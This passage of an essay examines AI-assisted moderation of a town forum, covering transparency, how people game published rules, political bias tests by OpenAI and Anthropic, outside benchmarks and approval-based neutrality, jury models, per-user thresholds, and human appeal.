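|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the brand | 44.9 | 53.7 | 52.3 | 41.1 |
| Trust in the platform | 45.5 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 |

Moderation raised trust on the opaque platform and lowered it on the transparent one. People who know that comments have been removed from a brand's page may suspect the brand of hiding complaints, whereas people who don't know just see a more pleasant page. Residents might react differently to a forum, which has less to sell. Even if they didn't, the result would be a poor argument for secrecy, because the extra trust depends on people not knowing what the platform does.

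A practitioner interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that improving detection often doesn't make users think the decisions are better. Another hoped for a process defensible enough that people acting in good faith would respect decisions they disagreed with.

Researchers have done much less on explaining judgements about sources. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) lists "why was this source judged unreliable" among the questions that need more work. Evidence about a source does help the agent itself. In 60 invented scenarios where a search had returned a misleading document, GPT-4.1 passed the information on to the user 90% of the time without a warning about the source and 25% of the time with one. All the documents were deceptive, so the test can't show how many honest sources such warnings would exclude. If the forum's agent showed residents the same kind of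 note, such as "this blog doesn't name its author", the blog's owner could correct the note or add a name.

### How disclosure helps people game the rules

Goldberg and colleagues note that platforms often obscure their moderation guidelines to stop users from gaming them. They consider this practice especially harmful in self-governing communities, where moderation depends on members' trust.

The worry that people will game a published standard is reasonable. Suppose the forum's owner announces that the agent hides comments scoring above 0.7 and lets residents check the scores of their drafts. Somebody who wants to insult the councillor can reword the insult until it scores 0.69. An explanation such as "hidden because of the word 'crook'" also shows the writer which word to replace. Similarly, if a reliability rating rewards sites for having a corrections policy, a dishonest site can quickly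 post one and never correct anything.

People can exploit rewards as easily as penalties. Goldberg and colleagues warn that if a platform promotes comments that show curiosity, people could phrase sarcasm as curiosity, such as "I'd love to know who taught the councillor to count."

People can game a rule when the system measures something other than what the rule is for. Publishing a rule against posting people's home addresses does little harm, because the easiest way to satisfy it is to stop posting addresses. A civility rule enforced by a score is much easier to game. The owner could therefore publish the rules, the reasons for decisions and the error rates for different groups, but keep the threshold private. Residents would then have to trust the owner to apply the same threshold to everyone, unless an outsider could inspect it.

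### Tests that companies run on themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) introduced a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older o3 model scored 0.138, and GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

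OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but it acknowledges that most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, the same estimate would allow for bias in almost 1% of those. The test also leaves out web search and the choice of sources, where Hagar's agents leaned left.

Anthropic's test followed in November 2025. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposing sides on the same topic, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In a later update on election safeguards, Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.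 With scores this close to the maximum, the test can hardly distinguish the best models any more.

The ranking also reflects differences in set-up, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. When the evidence favours one side, a model that reports this honestly will get a lower score, because it will produce one strong answer and one weak one.

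In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall, who ran the studies of perceived slant, objects to both companies using their own models as judges. He argues that a model may not detect a bias it shares, and models' grades often differ from the slant Americans see in the same answers. He also doubts that the public would trust a company to mark its own work, even if the grades were accurate.

Anthropic anticipated part of this and reran some of the test with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 and Claude agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the samples, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. Claude also ranked two rivals above itself, so there is no obvious favouritism. But models trained on similar text may agree because they share a blind spot, as the ratings of news outlets suggested. The judges differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political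 bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was neutral and apparently helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair counts as even-handed depends on the definition, which adding another judge can't settle.

Results depend more on the choice of measure than on the choice of judge. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged the opposing view, and Llama 4 scored 31%, close to Sonnet 4.5's 35%, although it was far behind on even-handedness. Anthropic chose even-handedness as its main measure, and says there is no agreed definition of political bias. It has published its questions and its instructions to the judge, so critics can change either and rerun the test.

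### Yardsticks from outside the companies

Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* calls for independent certifiers and compares today's AI companies to the American meatpackers who vouched for their own products before 1906. Forum AI builds evaluations of AI systems, so it stands to gain if its argument succeeds.

The test described in *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) covers sources as well as factual accuracy and neutrality. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards. Other specialists then labelled examples, and the researchers adjusted AI judges until they matched the labels. About 500 of the roughly 3,000 questions change every month, which makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers.

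Having people outside the company set the standard doesn't make it neutral. Wilde and colleagues flag outlets whose editorial independence they consider compromised by a state, and the flag affects a model's score for sources. Their examples include Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, and Russia's RT. The BBC is also publicly funded, but they don't flag it because they consider it editorially independent. Many people would defend that distinction, but plenty of Al Jazeera's readers would not, and it affects a model's score when it cites coverage of Gaza. In the final test, the specialists' chance-corrected agreement was 0.69 on this flag and 0.83 on types of source. Hall co-wrote the paper, though a few months earlier he had warned against an "expert"-driven monoculture in deciding what counts as evidence. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), whose neutrality rules also come from senior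 experts, does not claim that its definitions are the only or the best ones.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead base the standard on public approval. They asked 7,434 Americans to state their positions on 20 issues of values, such as abortion and gun control, and then to rate AI answers. An answer counts as neutral if no other available answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less, and if, among the answers that pass this test, it has the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

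| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

On these averages, Grok's default answers are as evenly balanced as the two-paragraph ones, but they fail the first condition because both sides like the two-paragraph answers better. Each side's approval of the two-paragraph answers was only 0.06 lower than for an answer that argued its own case. On abortion, though, conservatives' approval fell by 26 points, and one participant complained that on school vouchers "there are not two sides of this coin".

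Approval is a sensible measure for questions like these, which depend on values. It would work badly for the flooding question, because both sides could approve of a wrong answer. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards the truth, but they haven't tested this.

### Making room for more than one standard

The forum could show residents the spread of opinion instead of a single verdict. Under the remark about locking the sheds, a note might read "A third of residents see this as an attack, and four in five fairground people do." This keeps the minority's view visible, but the agent still has to decide whether to hide the comment.

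A jury model predicts how different annotators would label a comment. The operator chooses who sits on the jury, and the model calculates the likely vote. For the remark about the sheds, fairground people would need at least five of the 12 seats for the expected vote to be "attack". Training on ingroup labels also involves choosing whose judgement counts, but with a jury model a resident can read the list of jurors and object to it.

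However, the jurors are only predictions. Saakyan and colleagues built models to stand in for raters from different cultures, but these did no better than labelling everything unsafe. A simulated jury also lacks the varied knowledge of a real one, which is probably why averaging the news ratings a model gave in different partisan roles helped so little.

Members could instead write the rule themselves and have a model apply it, so that everyone can read the standard and propose changes. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that language models could help members draft rules together, and could simulate discussions so that moderators see what a rule might do before they adopt it. But models can struggle to follow local rules. GPT-5.2 did only modestly better than chance on Reddit's rules, and Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which the older ChatGPT 3.5 did worse than a coin toss in groups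 that required expertise.

Setting the sensitivity separately for each user avoids the need to agree. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, tested seven ways of doing this for the text that a model writes. They worked out each user's sensitivity from past ratings of AI replies:

sensitivity = sum of (dislike × toxicity) ÷ sum of dislike

Suppose a user gives 20 points out of 100 to a reply with a toxicity of 0.6, and 80 points to one with a toxicity of 0.1. The dislike weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the sensitivity is 0.5. A user who gives both replies 50 points has a sensitivity of 0.35, which is the average toxicity of the two. Someone who happened to see harsher replies would therefore look more sensitive even if they didn't mind them any more than other users did.

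The seven methods brought a small Llama model's replies 28% to 47% closer in toxicity to the replies users had preferred. The most effective method added instructions and examples to the prompt, but it mostly made replies milder for everyone. The model then also did worse on a general knowledge test. Results varied between demographic groups, and in one case the match got worse.

More simply, a forum could let each resident choose the toxicity score above which the agent hides other people's comments. But a personal threshold doesn't correct errors in the scores. Diaconescu and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, which has overrated the toxicity of harmless comments in African American English. A resident who chose a strict setting to avoid abuse would also miss harmless comments in that dialect without knowing it.

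### Majority rule or personal settings

Suppose the forum has 1,000 members, of whom 100 come from fairground families, and they vote on whether remarks like the one about the sheds should stay up. Eighty fairground members and 270 others want them hidden, but the other 650 members don't, so the remark stays. The result satisfies 65% of all members but only 20% of those from fairground families. If more such jokes follow, some of the 80 will probably stop posting, leaving fewer of them to vote next time. The forum then loses their side of the argument about the field, even though the agent hasn't hidden any fairground comments.

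With personal settings, all 1,000 members get what they want. But the 350 who object to the accusation no longer see it, so they can't answer it. The other 650 see it go unchallenged and may conclude that nobody minded. The agent would also have to choose which version of the thread to summarise for newcomers.

The versions diverge quickly. If 35% of members hide a remark, two random members have about a 55% chance of seeing the same thing (0.35² + 0.65²). With ten such remarks, the chance that they see the same thread falls to about 0.2% (0.55¹⁰). This assumes that people's choices on different remarks are unrelated. In practice, a sensitive person would hide most of them, so more threads would match, but many neighbours would still see different versions.

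One compromise is to collapse the remark behind a note saying that some members read it as an accusation of theft. Suppose 60% of fairground people and 60% of other members approve of the note, while 20% of fairground people and 70% of other members approve of leaving the remark up. Leaving it up has more approval across the whole membership, by 65% to 60%, but the note does better by Stray and colleagues' standard of equal approval.

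But somebody must first decide that fairground families count as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group at least as large as the number of members divided by the number of sides. With two sides, a group would need 500 of the forum's 1,000 members. The fairground families would be sure of a place only if the forum recognised ten sides.

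Stray and colleagues argue for common standards. They would rather have an information source that everyone trusts than rival sources for hostile groups, though they don't want every AI to be neutral. They add that equal approval gives a small group more weight than its size would. Anthropic also wants a shared standard for measuring bias, but this would still let models behave differently.

Goldberg and colleagues favour local control, because norms depend on the setting and members are more likely to accept rules they helped to write. Diaconescu and colleagues argue that a single standard of acceptable language will fail many of the people it covers. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hall sees merit in companies offering several models that express different political views, so that no company seems to dictate values to everyone. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality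 in AI* adds that a moderate position is itself political, so even a common standard is not neutral.

The case for a common standard is stronger when people have to decide something together. Fans of two kinds of music can use separate boards with separate rules and lose little. But the town has one field, and the council will make one decision about it, so residents need to see what their neighbours are saying. The forum would probably do best with one shared thread, a few firm rules against things such as threats, and notes on remarks that divide users.

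### Human review and appeal

Goldberg and colleagues want people to stay involved in moderation however good the models become. They propose that AI gather evidence for reports and appeals and rank them by urgency, while humans decide the hard cases. They mention AppealMod, which gives automated support to people who appeal and has helped with moderators' burnout. Panels of randomly chosen members could hear disputes, and penalties could start small and leave a way back to good standing. They also recommend paying moderators or supporting them in other ways, since volunteers face heavy workloads and sometimes threats from the people they moderate.

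Appeals help only the people who make them. In the earlier example of one threshold for two groups, the agent wrongly hid 19 of group A's comments and 57 of group B's. Suppose group A appeals half of these decisions but group B appeals only a fifth, perhaps because its members are less confident in the language or expect to lose. If moderators restore 80% of the appealed comments, group A gets back about 8 and group B about 9, leaving 11 and 48 wrongly hidden. Group B then loses more than four times as many acceptable comments as group A, up from three times before appeals. An owner who offers appeals should therefore also check a random sample of hidden comments that nobody appealed.

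People also can't appeal against something they never noticed. The owner of the residents' blog gets no message when the agent cites a newspaper instead, and the five people who mentioned the fair may not read the summary that leaves them out. Fairer summarising methods reduce such omissions, but residents would still need a way to report the rest. *Who Should Set the Standards?* describes a broader idea called contestability, in which users can influence how a system makes decisions as well as appeal against the results.

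Human reviewers have their own biases, which AI advice can change. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people in China judge disputes between customers and businesses from the review site Dianping. The researchers left some disputes unchanged and added one feature to one side's statement in others, such as a threat or an appeal to the platform's rules. Half the participants saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The table shows how strongly each feature shifted support towards the business, the more powerful party, in standardised units.

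| Added feature | No suggestion | With suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a rule | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Link that leads nowhere | No clear shift | 0.31 |
| Threat | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Expert language | 0.24 | No clear shift |
| Extra, irrelevant detail | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The suggestions made people much less responsive to threats and expert language. Li and colleagues also count compensation and extra detail among the biases that eased, because people who saw suggestions sided with businesses less often in those disputes. But compensation and extra detail swayed people about as much with suggestions as without them. Appeals to rules and empty links became more persuasive. The paper reports the same test statistic for three different results, apparently by mistake in at least one case, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

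The researchers based the suggestions on verdicts and reasons from Dianping's own volunteer reviewers, not on an AI's output, and kept the same verdict when they altered a dispute. The threat or the link might have changed a real model's verdict, so the study shows how people respond to advice that they believe comes from an AI and that stays the same when the features are added. Suggestions that gave reasons against the losing side's case raised support for customers by 9.5 points, while reasons in favour of the winning side had no clear effect.

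On the forum, the council is the powerful party. If an officer asks a volunteer to remove a comment because it "breaches section 4 of your rules", a suggestion from the agent could make the volunteer more likely to agree, even if section 4 is about advertising. One participant in the study trusted a link more because they assumed the AI had checked it. The forum's agent could check the cited rule and show the volunteer the text of section 4 next to the comment.
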